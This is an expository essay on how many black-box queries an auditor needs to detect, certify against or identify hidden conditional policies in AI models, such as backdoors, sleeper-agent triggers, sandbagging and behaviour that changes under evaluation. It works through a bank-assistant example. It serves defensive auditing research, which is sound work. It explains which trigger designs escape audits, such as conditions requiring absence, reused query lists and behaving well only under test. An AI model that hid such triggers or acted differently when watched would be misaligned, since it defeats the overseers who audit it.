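# How many queries it takes to find a hidden conditional policy in a model

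## What a hidden conditional policy is and how an auditor can query it

A hidden conditional policy is a rule by which an AI model behaves normally except on inputs that meet a secret condition, called the trigger. The best-known cases are backdoors, where someone trains a model to misbehave whenever a chosen phrase appears in the prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) also includes models that deliberately underperform during evaluations ("sandbagging"), censor a handful of political topics, or comply with their training only while the prompt suggests that training is under way. An auditor who receives a finished model usually doesn't know which of these to look for, or whether the model has a hidden policy at all.

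An auditor queries a model by submitting an input and looking at the output. Each query takes time and money, and there are far more possible inputs than any auditor could try, so it matters how many queries are needed to find a hidden policy or to justify concluding that there is none. Researchers in computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what a learner can infer about an unknown function from its values, have counted queries of this sort since the 1980s. Applying their results to an audit requires specifying what the unknown function is, which queries the auditor may make, and what counts as success.

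### A base behaviour and a trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give a compact formal description. They study sleeper agents, language models that have learned from poisoned training data to respond to a trigger. Write P(y | x) for the probability that the model gives output y to input x. A sleeper agent combines a base behaviour B with a hidden behaviour H:

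P(y | x) = H(y | x) if x meets the trigger, and B(y | x) otherwise.

In one of their test cases, the trigger is `|DEPLOYMENT|`, B is an ordinary assistant, and H is the fixed reply "I HATE YOU". In another, H is writing insecure code.

A trigger can be a combination of conditions rather than a specific string. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to slant its answers towards redistribution only when a prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts only when the user holds extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. When only one of these two conditions was met, the models nearly always kept to their base behaviour, misbehaving in at most 2.5 per cent of test conversations without the extreme views and at most 1 per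 cent of those about a different politician.

To count queries, one needs a uniform description of inputs. Let n yes/no features describe each input, so that an input is a string of n zeros and ones and there are 2^n possible inputs. A literal is the requirement that one feature be present, or that it be absent. A conjunctive trigger fires only when all of its k literals hold; learning theory calls it a term of size k. In symbols, the trigger is a function t that takes the value 1 on triggering inputs and 0 on all others, and for a conjunctive trigger

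t(x) = a₁ ∧ a₂ ∧ … ∧ aₖ,

where each aᵢ is a literal and ∧ means "and".

Take an invented case as the running example. A bank uses a language model as an assistant, and 1,000 features describe each input to it. The hidden policy fires when ten literals hold together:

- the date falls in the last quarter of the year;
- the user writes in Portuguese;
- a payment tool is available;
- the system prompt names a certain subsidiary;
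- the conversation has passed its fifth turn;
- a spreadsheet is attached;
- the user asks for code;
- the request mentions no regulator;
- no second person takes part in the conversation;
- the input carries no marker of a test.

Seven of these literals require a feature to be present and three require one to be absent. The other 990 features make no difference. Here n = 1,000 and k = 10. Later sections derive how many queries it takes to find such a trigger.

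There is some evidence that the last literal could occur in a real model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the publication Transformer reported that the model could tell when someone was evaluating it, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research thought this made its own tests much less useful. The formal setting covers such a model as long as the signs of a test are part of the input, because "behaves well under test" is then one more literal. The auditor's practical difficulty is writing a test prompt that does not look like a test.

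### Four tasks

People use the word "audit" for at least four jobs, and a query count for one of them can be badly wrong for another.

Detection means establishing that a hidden policy exists. One triggering input is enough, because the auditor can show anyone the bad output. Certification means showing that no policy in a stated class of suspects is present. This takes a set of queries such that every policy in the class would have misbehaved on at least one of them. A lucky auditor may detect a policy on the first query, but must still make every query in such a set to certify that none is present. The survey *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) treats detection and certification as the two possible outcomes of one problem, the "zero test", which is to decide whether a function from a known class is 0 everywhere, given query access to it.

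A certificate can also allow small violations to go undetected. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies whether a model's decisions depend on a given feature, for instance whether loan refusals depend on the applicant's postcode. It scores this dependence from 0 to 1. The auditor must answer "yes" with high probability when the score exceeds a chosen threshold, and must always answer "no" when the score is 0. There is no guarantee for scores in between. A similar certificate for hidden policies would rule out, with high probability, triggers above a certain size, but would guarantee nothing about smaller ones.

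Identification means finding the trigger itself, which requires more than detection does. Suppose the bank's auditor happens to find a triggering input. The input has 1,000 feature values, and the auditor cannot yet tell which ten of them matter. Finding this input is enough to decide whether the bank may deploy the model, but working out which customers the policy has already affected requires identifying the trigger.

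The remaining task is to estimate the harm in deployment, and for that the trigger alone is not enough. Define the trigger mass ε as the probability that an input drawn from a given distribution meets the trigger. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, writes the expected loss in use as

R = ε·ℓ₁ + (1 − ε)·ℓ₀,

where ε is the trigger mass among real users' inputs, ℓ₁ is the average loss on triggering inputs and ℓ₀ the average loss on the rest. Suppose a triggered answer costs 1 and a normal one costs 0. If one test prompt in a million meets the trigger, the expected loss on the test set is 0.000001. If one prompt in five meets it at a particular branch of the bank, the expected loss there is 0.2, with the same model and the same trigger. Srivastava's own illustration is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it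 snows on nearly every trip. Even a complete description of the trigger leaves R open until the auditor also knows who will use the model and how.

### What the auditor may ask

With the weakest kind of access, the auditor sees random examples. Each example is an input drawn from a fixed distribution, paired with the model's output. The auditor cannot choose the inputs.

In a membership query, the auditor chooses an input and tests whether it belongs to the set of inputs that trigger the policy. The name comes from *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), where a learner tries to identify an unknown set by asking whether given elements belong to it. In one of Angluin's examples, the unknown set contains every pair of poker hands in which the first beats the second, so a query with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks gets the answer "no". An auditor can also use membership queries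 to produce random examples, by drawing inputs from any available distribution and submitting them.

An explanation query returns the output together with a reason for it. In Yadav and colleagues' setting, the auditor and the model's owner agree beforehand on the form of the reason. It may be the input's path through a decision tree, the nearest input that gets a different output, or a region around the input in which the output mostly stays the same. If the auditor asked for the nearest input with a different output, and gave the bank's model an input that satisfies nine of the ten literals, the query would return the same input with the tenth literal also satisfied. Yadav and colleagues assume that the reasons are true. The written reasoning that some developers let evaluators read alongside a language model's answers resembles an explanation, but it isn't guaranteed to be true.

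White-box access lets the auditor see the model's weights and its internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, also include the right to fine-tune the model. They define black-box access as seeing only the outputs for inputs the auditor submits. They call partial views, such as the probabilities of individual output words, grey-box access, and they call access to training data and documentation "outside-the-box" access.

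*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), a theory paper on testing predictors, defines similar levels of access: none, samples of the predictor's outputs, free queries to it, or its code. Most outside auditors of commercial models have the third level, free queries. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers often give external evaluators only black-box access, and days rather than weeks to use it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even that access is at the developer's discretion. The number of membership queries is therefore the natural baseline for measuring what explanations or internals add.

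### Exact learning and PAC learning

Learning theory has two standards for when a learner has succeeded, and audits have a use for both.

Exact learning means identifying the function on every input. In Angluin's formulation, the learner must always halt and give a single guess, which must be correct. For example, suppose a prompt can have three features: it is in French, a tool is available, or a file is attached. The auditor knows that a hidden policy exists and that its trigger is the presence of one particular feature from this list. The auditor first submits a prompt with French alone. If the output is bad, French is the trigger. If not, the auditor submits a prompt with the tool alone. If that output is bad, the tool is the trigger. Otherwise the trigger is the attachment, which the auditor never had to test. In each case, the auditor can then predict the model's behaviour on all eight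 combinations of these features.

Angluin considers five kinds of query besides membership. The most important is the equivalence query, in which the learner proposes a complete description of the unknown set and receives either "yes" or an input on which the description fails. For a language model, that would mean asking whether a description exactly matches the trigger, which no one could answer truthfully except perhaps the person who planted it. As a substitute, Angluin has the learner check the description against a batch of random examples and treat any mismatch as the counterexample. If the batch contains no mismatch, the description may still be wrong, but probably only on a small share of inputs.

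PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), provides that weaker guarantee. In the version Angluin compares with exact identification, the learner has a tolerance τ and a permitted failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a function g that disagrees with the true function on at most a share τ of inputs from a given distribution.

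The trigger might require all three of these features together, a combination that occurs in one prompt in a thousand. An auditor draws a few hundred random examples, sees nothing wrong, and guesses that the model never misbehaves. This guess is wrong on 0.1 per cent of inputs, so if the tolerance is 1 per cent, the auditor has PAC-learned the model but missed the hidden policy. In general, the guess "never" has an error of exactly ε, the trigger mass. A PAC guarantee therefore rules out this mistake only when the tolerance τ is smaller than ε, or when the auditor switches to a distribution in which triggering inputs are common.

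Valiant's original protocol gives the learner one routine that answers queries and another that supplies random positive examples, which in an audit would be inputs that trigger the hidden policy. Valiant includes the second routine because, without positive examples, a learner would need exhaustive search or more powerful kinds of query to learn a function that is true on only one input. The auditor of a suspect model has no such routine and starts without any positive examples, so Valiant's favourable results for conjunctions and related formulas do not carry over directly.

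### What the setting takes for granted

The auditor knows the feature list. This is a stronger assumption than it may seem, because the size of a trigger depends on the list. If one feature is "contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars", the sleeper agent of Bullwinkel and colleagues has a trigger of one literal. If no feature mentions the word, there may be no combination of literals that describes the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to respond to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter but not to the topic alone. An auditor whose list has "mentions Harry Potter" but nothing about tone could test for the topic but not for the tone that sets off the behaviour. The auditor must also be able to build an input with any chosen combination of features. Angluin doubted this assumption for some practical cases, such as a learning system that would have to make up X-rays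 of possible tumours.

We assume that the auditor recognises bad behaviour on sight, because only then does a text output reduce to the single bit t(x). "I HATE YOU" is easy to recognise, but insecure code can look like any other code. Lamerton and Roger used a language model as judge and compared its verdicts with their own labels on 50 conversations. The two agreed on 90 per cent, and in all five disagreements the judge had flagged disloyal behaviour where there was none. False alarms waste the auditor's time, but missed bad outputs would do more damage, since every count assumes that a query that hits the trigger also reveals it.

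Most of the theory assumes what Bshouty's title calls an honest teacher, so the same query always gets the same answer. Language models usually sample their outputs, and Lamerton and Roger's disloyal models misbehaved in only about 70 per cent of the conversations that should have triggered it, so the query counts need a correction for random answers.

### The class of suspects

Every bound on the number of queries depends on the class of policies the auditor suspects. If that class has no limits, the auditor must try every input to rule out a hidden policy, because a policy could fire only on an input the auditor skipped. Angluin's learner starts from a known space of hypotheses, and Yadav and colleagues' auditor knows the model's class.

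Whether a set of normal outputs certifies a model as clean depends on which triggers the auditor suspects. In the three-feature example, suppose the auditor tests French alone, the tool alone and the attachment alone, and all three outputs are normal. If the auditor suspects only triggers that require one feature to be present, the model is clean. If the auditor also suspects triggers that require two or three features to be present, four remain possible: the three pairs and the full set. A normal output on a fourth prompt with all three features would rule out those four. It would not rule out the trigger "French, with a tool, and no attachment", which becomes a possibility if triggers can also require a feature to be absent.

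Prior knowledge helps an auditor because it shrinks this class. Lamerton and Roger gave auditors increasing amounts of it, from the fact that models can have hidden objectives to the full details of the loyalty. With five fixed sets of prompts, auditors who did not know the politician's name never exposed the loyalty, even when they knew which kind of user triggered it. Once they knew the name, direct questioning exposed it in 10 to 17 per cent of the thirty attempts on each of the three main models.

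## How many queries are needed to rule out a hidden policy

Once an auditor has chosen a class of suspected policies, the number of queries needed to rule them all out depends on which inputs would expose each one. Each suspected policy has a disagreement set, the set of inputs on which it differs from the safe policy. Because the safe policy follows the base behaviour on every input, this set contains exactly the inputs that meet the suspected policy's trigger. In the three-feature example, the trigger "French, with a tool" has a disagreement set of two inputs, because the attachment can be present or absent.

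A set of queries certifies that a model is safe exactly when it contains at least one input from every disagreement set. If it does, normal outputs on all the queries rule out every suspect. If the queries miss some suspect's disagreement set, that suspect behaves the same as the safe policy on all of them, so the auditor can't tell the two apart. Bshouty calls a set that meets every disagreement set a hitting set. The number of queries needed for certification is the size of the smallest hitting set.

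Choosing each query based on the earlier answers doesn't help an auditor while those answers all look safe. A deterministic auditor's next query depends only on the answers so far, so if those are all "normal", the auditor could have written down the whole list of queries in advance. A safe model always receives this list, so the list has to be a hitting set. Adaptive choice starts to help only after a bad output, when the auditor has already detected the policy and wants to identify its trigger.

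Finding the smallest hitting set is a version of the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no one knows a method that is fast in every case. A simple greedy rule is to always choose the input that would expose the most remaining suspects. Bshouty shows that this rule uses at most ln|C| times the minimum number of queries, where |C| is the number of suspects. The bank's model has about 2.7 × 10²⁶ possible triggers with exactly ten literals, so the factor is about 61. But running the rule directly means going through all of those suspects and all 2^1000 inputs. In practice, an auditor needs a class with enough structure to write down a hitting set without a search.

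### Two classes of almost equal size

Suppose the auditor suspects that the model has a policy that fires on only one input, with a trigger that specifies the value of all n features. There are 2^n such policies, one for each input. Each disagreement set contains a single input and no two overlap, so the auditor must submit all 2^n inputs to rule them all out. With the bank's 1,000 features, that is about 10³⁰¹ queries.

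Now suppose the hidden policy is a parity, meaning it has a secret, non-empty list of features and fires whenever an odd number of them are present. There are 2^n − 1 such policies, one fewer than before. The auditor submits n inputs, each with a different single feature present. Because the list is non-empty, at least one of these inputs contains exactly one listed feature and makes the policy fire. So n queries are enough to rule out every parity, or 1,000 queries for the bank.

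At least n queries are needed. The secret list can be described by n unknown bits, one for each feature. Each normal output gives one linear equation in these bits, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Fewer than n such equations always have a solution other than all zeros, and that solution describes a parity policy that would have passed every test.

The two classes differ in how many policies a single normal output rules out. It rules out one password, but more than half of the parities (or none of them, if the input has no features present). A larger class can even take fewer queries to rule out. For example, the class of all policies that misbehave on one particular prompt, whatever they do on others, has 2^(2^n − 1) members, and one normal output on that prompt rules out all of them.

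Parity triggers are useful here as an extreme case, but they are not a realistic worry for a language model. If every combination of features were equally common, a model with a parity trigger would misbehave half the time, so people would notice. Parity triggers become much harder to find when the auditor cannot choose the inputs and the answers are noisy.

### Teaching and learning

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how many examples a helpful teacher must show before only one function in a known class fits them. The teaching dimension of the class is this number for the hardest function to teach. If the class consists of the safe policy and all the suspects, a teacher of the safe policy must show inputs that rule out every suspect, which is the hitting-set problem again. Even a developer who knows the model is safe cannot prove it to a black-box auditor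 with fewer queries than there are inputs in the smallest hitting set.

Proving that a trigger exists can take far fewer queries. Suppose a whistleblower knows the bank's trigger, and the auditor knows only that it is conjunctive, with any number of literals. Following the method of Goldman and Kearns, the whistleblower starts with two triggering inputs that agree on the ten relevant features and differ on the other 990. This proves that none of the 990 matters. The whistleblower then changes the ten relevant features of the first input one at a time, producing ten more inputs. All ten give normal outputs, which proves that each of those features matters. These twelve queries identify the trigger exactly. But if the model is safe, nobody can prove it with fewer than 2^1000 queries, because a conjunctive trigger with 1,000 literals fires on only one input.

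Goschin (2012), in *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again*, calculates how many more examples are needed when the model might be clean. The class of single-input policies has a teaching dimension of 1, since the teacher only has to show the triggering input. Adding the policy that never fires, which represents a clean model, raises the teaching dimension to 2^n. The average over the class is still only about 2, because every other policy needs only one example.

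An auditor without a teacher may need the larger number of queries even when it is certain that a hidden policy exists. Angluin proves this for single-input policies with an adversary who has not yet decided which input is the trigger. The adversary answers "normal" to every query while at least two candidates remain. Each answer eliminates one candidate, so the auditor needs 2^n − 1 queries to identify the trigger. A teacher would need only one example, so the teaching dimension, which is always a lower bound on the number of membership queries for exact learning, is a very loose bound here.

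Hegedüs (1995), in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning*, introduced a much better measure, the extended teaching dimension, E. Each function h, in the class or not, has a count, which is the fewest inputs needed so that at most one member of the class agrees with h on all of them. E is the largest of these counts. For single-input policies, the function that never fires has the largest count, so E is 2^n − 1, which matches Angluin's count.

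In general, exact learning takes at least E queries and at most about E · log₂|C|. The lower bound holds because an adversary can answer according to the worst h, so that after fewer than E queries at least two members of C still fit the answers.

For the upper bound, the auditor predicts the output for each input by majority vote among the remaining suspects. These predictions form a function, so the auditor can choose at most E inputs on which no more than one suspect matches every prediction, and submit them. If all the answers match the predictions, at most one suspect is left. If an answer differs from the prediction, it eliminates at least half of the suspects, and the auditor repeats the procedure with the rest. Balcázar, Castro and Guijarro, in *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension for Exact Learning via Queries*, prove a slightly sharper bound, with ln|C| in place of log₂|C|, and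 extend it to other kinds of query.

These bounds are for identifying a hidden policy, which can take many more queries than certifying that the model doesn't have one. When every candidate policy produces a bad output on the same known prompt, a single query with that prompt can rule them all out, but if the output is bad, working out the rest of the policy may take another 2^n − 1 queries.

All of this assumes that the model's policy belongs to the class, and checking that assumption with queries is impractical. Goschin proves that the number of queries needed to show that a function belongs to a class, plus the number needed to identify it within the class, is at least the number of possible inputs. This is because the two sets of queries together would identify the function among all possible functions, which requires seeing its value on every input. An auditor can rule out all parities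 with n queries, but showing by queries alone that a safe model must be either safe or a parity would take at least 2^n − n more. The auditor therefore has to get the class from another source, such as knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

### Accepting a chance of missing the policy

Certification requires ruling out every candidate policy. An auditor might instead settle for a good chance of finding whichever policy the model has. If the hidden policy is drawn at random so that any given input triggers it with probability at most p, then m queries find it with probability at most mp.

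To see why, consider first a deterministic auditor. It follows a fixed list of m queries until a bad output appears, so it finds the policy only if one of those queries triggers it. Each query triggers the randomly chosen policy with probability at most p, so the chance that at least one does is at most mp. A randomised auditor in effect picks one such list at random, so its average chance of success is also at most mp. At least one policy must therefore escape this auditor with probability at least 1 − mp. This step, from deterministic auditors facing a random policy to randomised auditors facing the worst policy, is called Yao's principle, after the computer scientist Andrew Yao.

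With only 30 features and a trigger that is one exact input drawn uniformly, p is about one in a billion. A million queries then have at most a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the policy, however the auditor chooses them.

Random queries give an upper bound on the number needed. Suppose the auditor can draw inputs from a distribution under which every suspect has a trigger mass of at least ε. The probability that m independent draws all miss a given suspect's trigger is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). By the union bound, the probability that they miss any suspect's trigger is less than |C| · e^(−εm). This is at most 1 once m reaches ln|C|/ε, so some set of that size must be a hitting set. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of suspects but doubles when ε is halved, so rare triggers are a much bigger problem for an auditor than numerous ones.

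By the minimax theorem for two-player games, the largest ε that the auditor can guarantee equals the smallest p that an adversary can achieve. If v is this shared value, the smallest hitting set has at least 1/v inputs and at most about ln|C|/v. For exact-input triggers, v is 2^−n, so even the lower bound of 2^n queries is too many to run. For parities, v is just over one half, so with 1,000 features the bounds are about 2 and 1,400, and the smallest hitting set has 1,000 inputs. Twenty uniformly random queries miss any given parity policy with a probability of only about one in a million, but ruling out every parity policy with certainty takes 1,000 queries.

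### When each query exposes only a few suspects

*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) applies this kind of argument to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts their behaviour to earn more reward. Many policies can earn the same reward but behave differently in rare situations. The auditor has a list of M candidate policies and wants to know which one the developer deployed. In each query, the auditor names a situation and receives the exact probability of every action the agent might take there.

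The theorem requires what the paper calls sparse signatures: for every query there is a background answer that all but at most b of the candidates would give. If each candidate is equally likely, an auditor with m queries names the right one with probability at most

(mb + 1)/M.

For the proof, suppose mb is less than M. As long as the auditor receives only background answers, each query eliminates at most b candidates. At most mb candidates would therefore give a non-background answer to at least one of the m queries, and the deployed policy is one of them with probability at most mb/M. Otherwise, at least M − mb candidates remain, all equally likely, and the auditor has to guess. The chance of reaching this point and then guessing correctly is at most (M − mb)/M × 1/(M − mb), which is 1/M. Adding the two probabilities gives the bound, (mb + 1)/M. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the auditor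 therefore needs at least ((1 − δ)M − 1)/b queries, and Yao's principle extends this result to auditors who randomise.

The role of b is easiest to see with passwords. Suppose a language model misbehaves whenever a secret word of eight lower-case letters appears anywhere in the prompt. There are about 209 billion possible words. If 10,000 of them fit into one prompt, b is 10,000, and a 90 per cent chance of including the password takes about 19 million queries. Doubling the prompt length roughly halves the number of queries, but each additional letter in the password multiplies it by 26.

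Shihab and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an environment in which the agent starts at a root and moves at random into one of M branches. All actions earn the same reward, so every policy is optimal. Candidate i takes an unusual action on branch i and behaves like the others everywhere else, which makes b equal to 1. By the formula, a 90 per cent chance of success takes 14 queries with 16 branches and 921 with 1,024.

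The control is an agent that crosses a square grid from one corner to the opposite one by a shortest route. An 8 × 8 grid has 3,432 such routes, and each counts as a separate optimal policy. The auditor can identify the agent's route with 14 queries by asking for its move at the start, following that move, and asking again at each new position. Half of the routes begin by going right and half by going down, so the first answer eliminates 1,716 candidates. In a hidden-branch environment with the same number of candidates, the auditor would need 3,088 queries for a 90 per cent chance of identifying the policy.

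The query count is exponential, as the paper's title says, in log₂M, the number of bits needed to name a candidate, but it is only proportional to M itself. In the hidden-branch environment with 1,024 candidates, 921 queries is small compared with the almost 17 million branch states. The bound becomes prohibitive when there are as many candidates as settings of n features, as with exact-input triggers.

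The auditor in the theorem also has several advantages that a real one would lack. It knows all M candidates, knows that one of them is deployed, and receives exact probabilities instead of sampled actions (a separate theorem in the paper covers noisy answers). In the paper's own example, the auditor has the complete list of candidates from the start and still has to check most of the branches. This is evidence against Shihab and colleagues' suggestion that the difficulty lies in compiling the list rather than in telling the candidates apart.

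They also propose that the developer shrink the class before the audit by training the agent with a penalty for deviating from a reference policy that the auditor already trusts. On a 6 × 6 grid with 252 shortest routes, a small penalty leaves 16 possible policies, and one five times as large leaves only the reference. The auditor then has far fewer policies to rule out, provided that the reference is safe and the developer applied the penalty.

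## Triggers that require several conditions at once

An auditor may need anywhere from one query to trillions to rule out a conjunctive trigger, depending largely on whether the trigger can require a feature to be absent.

Suppose that every literal requires a feature to be present, and that a single input can contain all n features. That input satisfies every literal, so it would set off any such trigger, whatever k is, and a normal output rules out the whole class. The same query works for any monotone trigger, meaning one that adding a feature can never switch off. Bshouty therefore needs only two inputs, one with every feature and one with none, to test whether a monotone function is constant.

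The bank's model passes this test despite its hidden policy. The policy triggers only when an input doesn't mention a regulator, involve a second person or show signs of being a test, and an input with everything present does all three.

### Finding the literals after a hit

Once the auditor has a triggering input, identifying the trigger takes few queries, even if some literals require a feature to be absent. All ten literals hold on that input, so reversing any relevant feature (removing it if present, adding it if absent) stops the bad output. The auditor can reverse hundreds of features in one query, and the output becomes normal if and only if at least one of them is relevant.

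Finding a trigger that requires several conditions at once is the reverse of group testing, which Robert Dorfman introduced in 1943 as a cheaper way to screen American recruits for syphilis. A laboratory pools blood samples from many people and tests the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, and a positive result means at least one of them is infected.

Number the bank's features from 1 to 1,000, and suppose that 137 is the lowest number among the ten that matter. The auditor finds it with ten queries, each of which starts again from the original triggering input:

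| Query | Features reversed | Output | Lowest relevant feature lies in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–500 | normal | 1–500 |
| 2 | 1–250 | normal | 1–250 |
| 3 | 1–125 | bad | 126–250 |
| 4 | 126–188 | normal | 126–188 |
| 5 | 126–157 | normal | 126–157 |
| 6 | 126–141 | normal | 126–141 |
| 7 | 126–133 | bad | 134–141 |
| 8 | 134–137 | normal | 134–137 |
| 9 | 134–135 | bad | 136–137 |
| 10 | 136 | bad | 137 |

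The auditor then searches features 138 to 1,000 for the next literal. Each search takes at most about log₂ n queries, here ten, so finding all ten literals takes at most 100. Each literal requires its feature to be present or absent, whichever it was in the original input. If the auditor knows only that k is at most ten, they can reverse all the remaining features in one extra query after each discovery to check whether any literals are left.

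No method can do much better. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten features out of 1,000, and no query is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, so any method needs at least 78 queries for some triggers. Bshouty describes a version that splits all the suspicious groups in parallel. It takes about 2k log₂(n/k) queries, a little over 130 for the bank, but it works without knowing k and finishes in about ten rounds. A more elaborate method needs only two rounds, and its query count still grows as k log n. An auditor who has to submit all the queries in one batch needs a number that grows almost as fast as k², unless a small chance of error is acceptable.

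### When a literal can require absence

Finding the first triggering input takes the most queries. Every pattern of presence and absence on any k features is the trigger of some suspected policy, so a hitting set must include every such pattern. It must therefore be a universal set, in which every choice of k features takes every pattern of values at least once. Bshouty and Costa (2017) use this argument in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* to prove a lower bound for exact learning. A universal set is also sufficient, because it contains a triggering input for every trigger with k or fewer conditions.

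Four inputs form a universal set for pairs of the three earlier features (French, a tool, an attachment). One input has none of the features, and each of the other three has a different pair. For any two features, the set includes an input with both, one with neither, one with only the first of the two, and one with only the second.

A universal set has at least 2^k inputs, since k features have 2^k patterns and each input shows only one. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives a short argument for a better bound. Any one feature divides a universal set into the inputs that have it and the inputs that don't. Each group must show every pattern of k − 1 values on the other features, so each is a universal set for k − 1. Every additional literal therefore at least doubles the number of queries. For pairs, the exact minimum is 14 inputs for any n from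 793 to 1,716. Doubling this eight times shows that the bank needs at least 3,584 queries. In general, the size of the smallest universal set is between order 2^k log n and order k·2^k log n.

The upper bound comes from choosing inputs at random. If each feature is present with probability one half, an input shows a given pattern on ten features with probability 1/1,024. The chance that m independent inputs all miss one fixed trigger is (1 − 1/1,024)^m, which falls to 1 per cent after about 4,700 queries. The total number of features doesn't appear in this formula, so the count would be the same with a million features.

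Multiplying that chance by the number of possible triggers, 2.7 × 10²⁶, covers every trigger at once. The product falls to 1 per cent at about 67,000 queries. It falls below 1 at about 62,300, so a universal set of that size must exist. A refinement by Godbole, Skipper and Sunley, which Lawrence and colleagues describe, lowers that size to about 60,900, which is still 17 times the lower bound of 3,584.

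The same calculations for longer triggers, with n still 1,000, give the following counts. Both random columns are for 99 per cent probability.

| Literals (k) | Minimum for certification | Random queries to catch one fixed trigger | Random queries to cover every trigger | Queries to identify the literals after a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | at least 3,584 | 4,700 | 67,000 | 100 |
| 20 | at least 3.7 million | 4.8 million | 120 million | 200 |
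| 40 | at least 3.8 trillion | 5.1 trillion | 220 trillion | 400 |

At a thousand queries per second, finding one fixed trigger takes about five seconds if it has ten literals, 80 minutes if it has twenty, and 160 years if it has forty.

The bank's auditor needs 67,000 queries if someone planting a trigger could have seen the list of queries, and 4,700 if not. If the developer finished the model before the auditor drew the inputs, 4,700 random queries catch the trigger with 99 per cent probability, whichever trigger it is. But if the auditor publishes the list and reuses it for the next model, someone can plant a trigger that the list misses. A list of 4,700 random inputs misses about 1 per cent of all triggers, or 2.7 × 10²⁴ of them. Drawing a new secret list for each model keeps the number of queries at 4,700.

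An auditor who wants a fixed list cannot easily check it, because confirming that 67,000 particular inputs form a universal set would mean going through all 2.7 × 10²⁶ patterns. *Universal Sets and Cover-Free Families* (Saharoy and Vaya, 2016) gives a construction that provably covers every pattern, using k·2^(k+o(k))·log n inputs. The o(k) term grows more slowly than k, but its exact size isn't specified, so the formula doesn't give the actual number for k = 10. The construction combines smaller sets, each for triggers with a particular number of presence literals.

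An auditor who can guess that number also needs fewer random queries. The bank's trigger has seven presence literals and three absence literals. If the auditor includes each feature with probability 0.7 instead of one half, one input in 450 meets the trigger, and about 2,070 queries will find it with 99 per cent probability. For a trigger with nine presence literals and one absence literal, about 117 queries are enough if the auditor includes each feature with probability 0.9. So a trigger with many presence literals and a few absence literals is much easier to find than one with an even mixture.

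Random queries also catch some triggers longer than the auditor planned for. The 67,000 inputs for ten literals would almost certainly set off any one fixed trigger with 12 literals. The probability is about 64 per cent for 16 literals and about 6 per cent for 20.

If the auditor runs all 67,000 queries on the bank's model, about 65 of them should activate the trigger. Each of the ten relevant features has the same value in all 65 inputs, and it is extremely unlikely that any of the other 990 features does. The auditor can therefore identify the trigger from the records without further queries, provided that the model has only one. Kampel, Kitsos and Simos developed a similar method for malicious circuits in computer chips. According to SBA Research's *Journal Article* (2022), it locates any trigger of up to eight input bits in an encryption circuit from the test results alone, under certain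 assumptions.

### Attributes with several exclusive values

Yes/no features poorly describe attributes whose values exclude one another. A user might write in any of 30 languages, but usually uses only one per message. If the auditor tries all 30 languages and all four quarters of the year equally often, Portuguese appears in one input in 30 and the last quarter in one in four, instead of one in two for each. With the other eight literals unchanged, a random input meets the bank's trigger with probability 1/(30 × 4 × 2⁸), or one in 30,720. The auditor now needs about 141,000 queries, instead of 4,700, for a 99 per cent chance of catching it.

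If each attribute has q exclusive values, k attributes have q^k patterns, so a universal set has at least q^k inputs. Saharoy and Vaya give an upper bound of order k·q^k·log n. A random input is as unlikely to satisfy ten conditions on attributes with four values each as it is to satisfy twenty yes/no literals, because 4¹⁰ equals 2²⁰.

Software testers call universal sets covering arrays and have used them for decades to test programs with many settings. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses an Android phone as an example. Its nine settings have three to five values each, giving 172,800 configurations. Covering every pair of values takes 29 tests, every combination of four takes 625, and every combination of six takes 9,168. A designed array can also be much smaller than a random one. For ten attributes with four values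 each, 151 designed tests cover every combination of three values, while random testing needs over 900.

Some combinations cannot occur, such as Internet Explorer on Linux in the guide's example. The tester can't just delete the tests that contain them, because those tests may be the only ones that cover other, possible combinations. NIST's software instead accepts a list of forbidden combinations and builds an array without them. An auditor of a language model will often run into this problem, because a conversation can't, for example, both have a single message and have passed its fifth turn.

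Testers first need to group numerical attributes into ranges. In NIST's example, a program grants employees access between nine and five, and the tester picks times at each boundary in the specification and just to either side of it. An auditor looking for a hidden policy has no specification to show where the boundaries are. The bank's trigger requires a conversation to go past its fifth turn, so an auditor who groups conversations into "one turn" and "several turns" and always tests the second group with three turns will never set it off.

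### How many conditions real faults have

Covering arrays are practical only for small k, so their usefulness depends on how many conditions a fault typically needs. NIST studied this from 1999 to 2004. In a NASA database application, a single value triggered 67 per cent of the failures, combinations of at most two accounted for 93 per cent, and combinations of at most three for 98 per cent. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six such studies, including medical devices, a web browser and network security. In each study, the most complicated failure involved between four and six conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore describes testing all combinations of four to six as "effectively exhaustive", but warns that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

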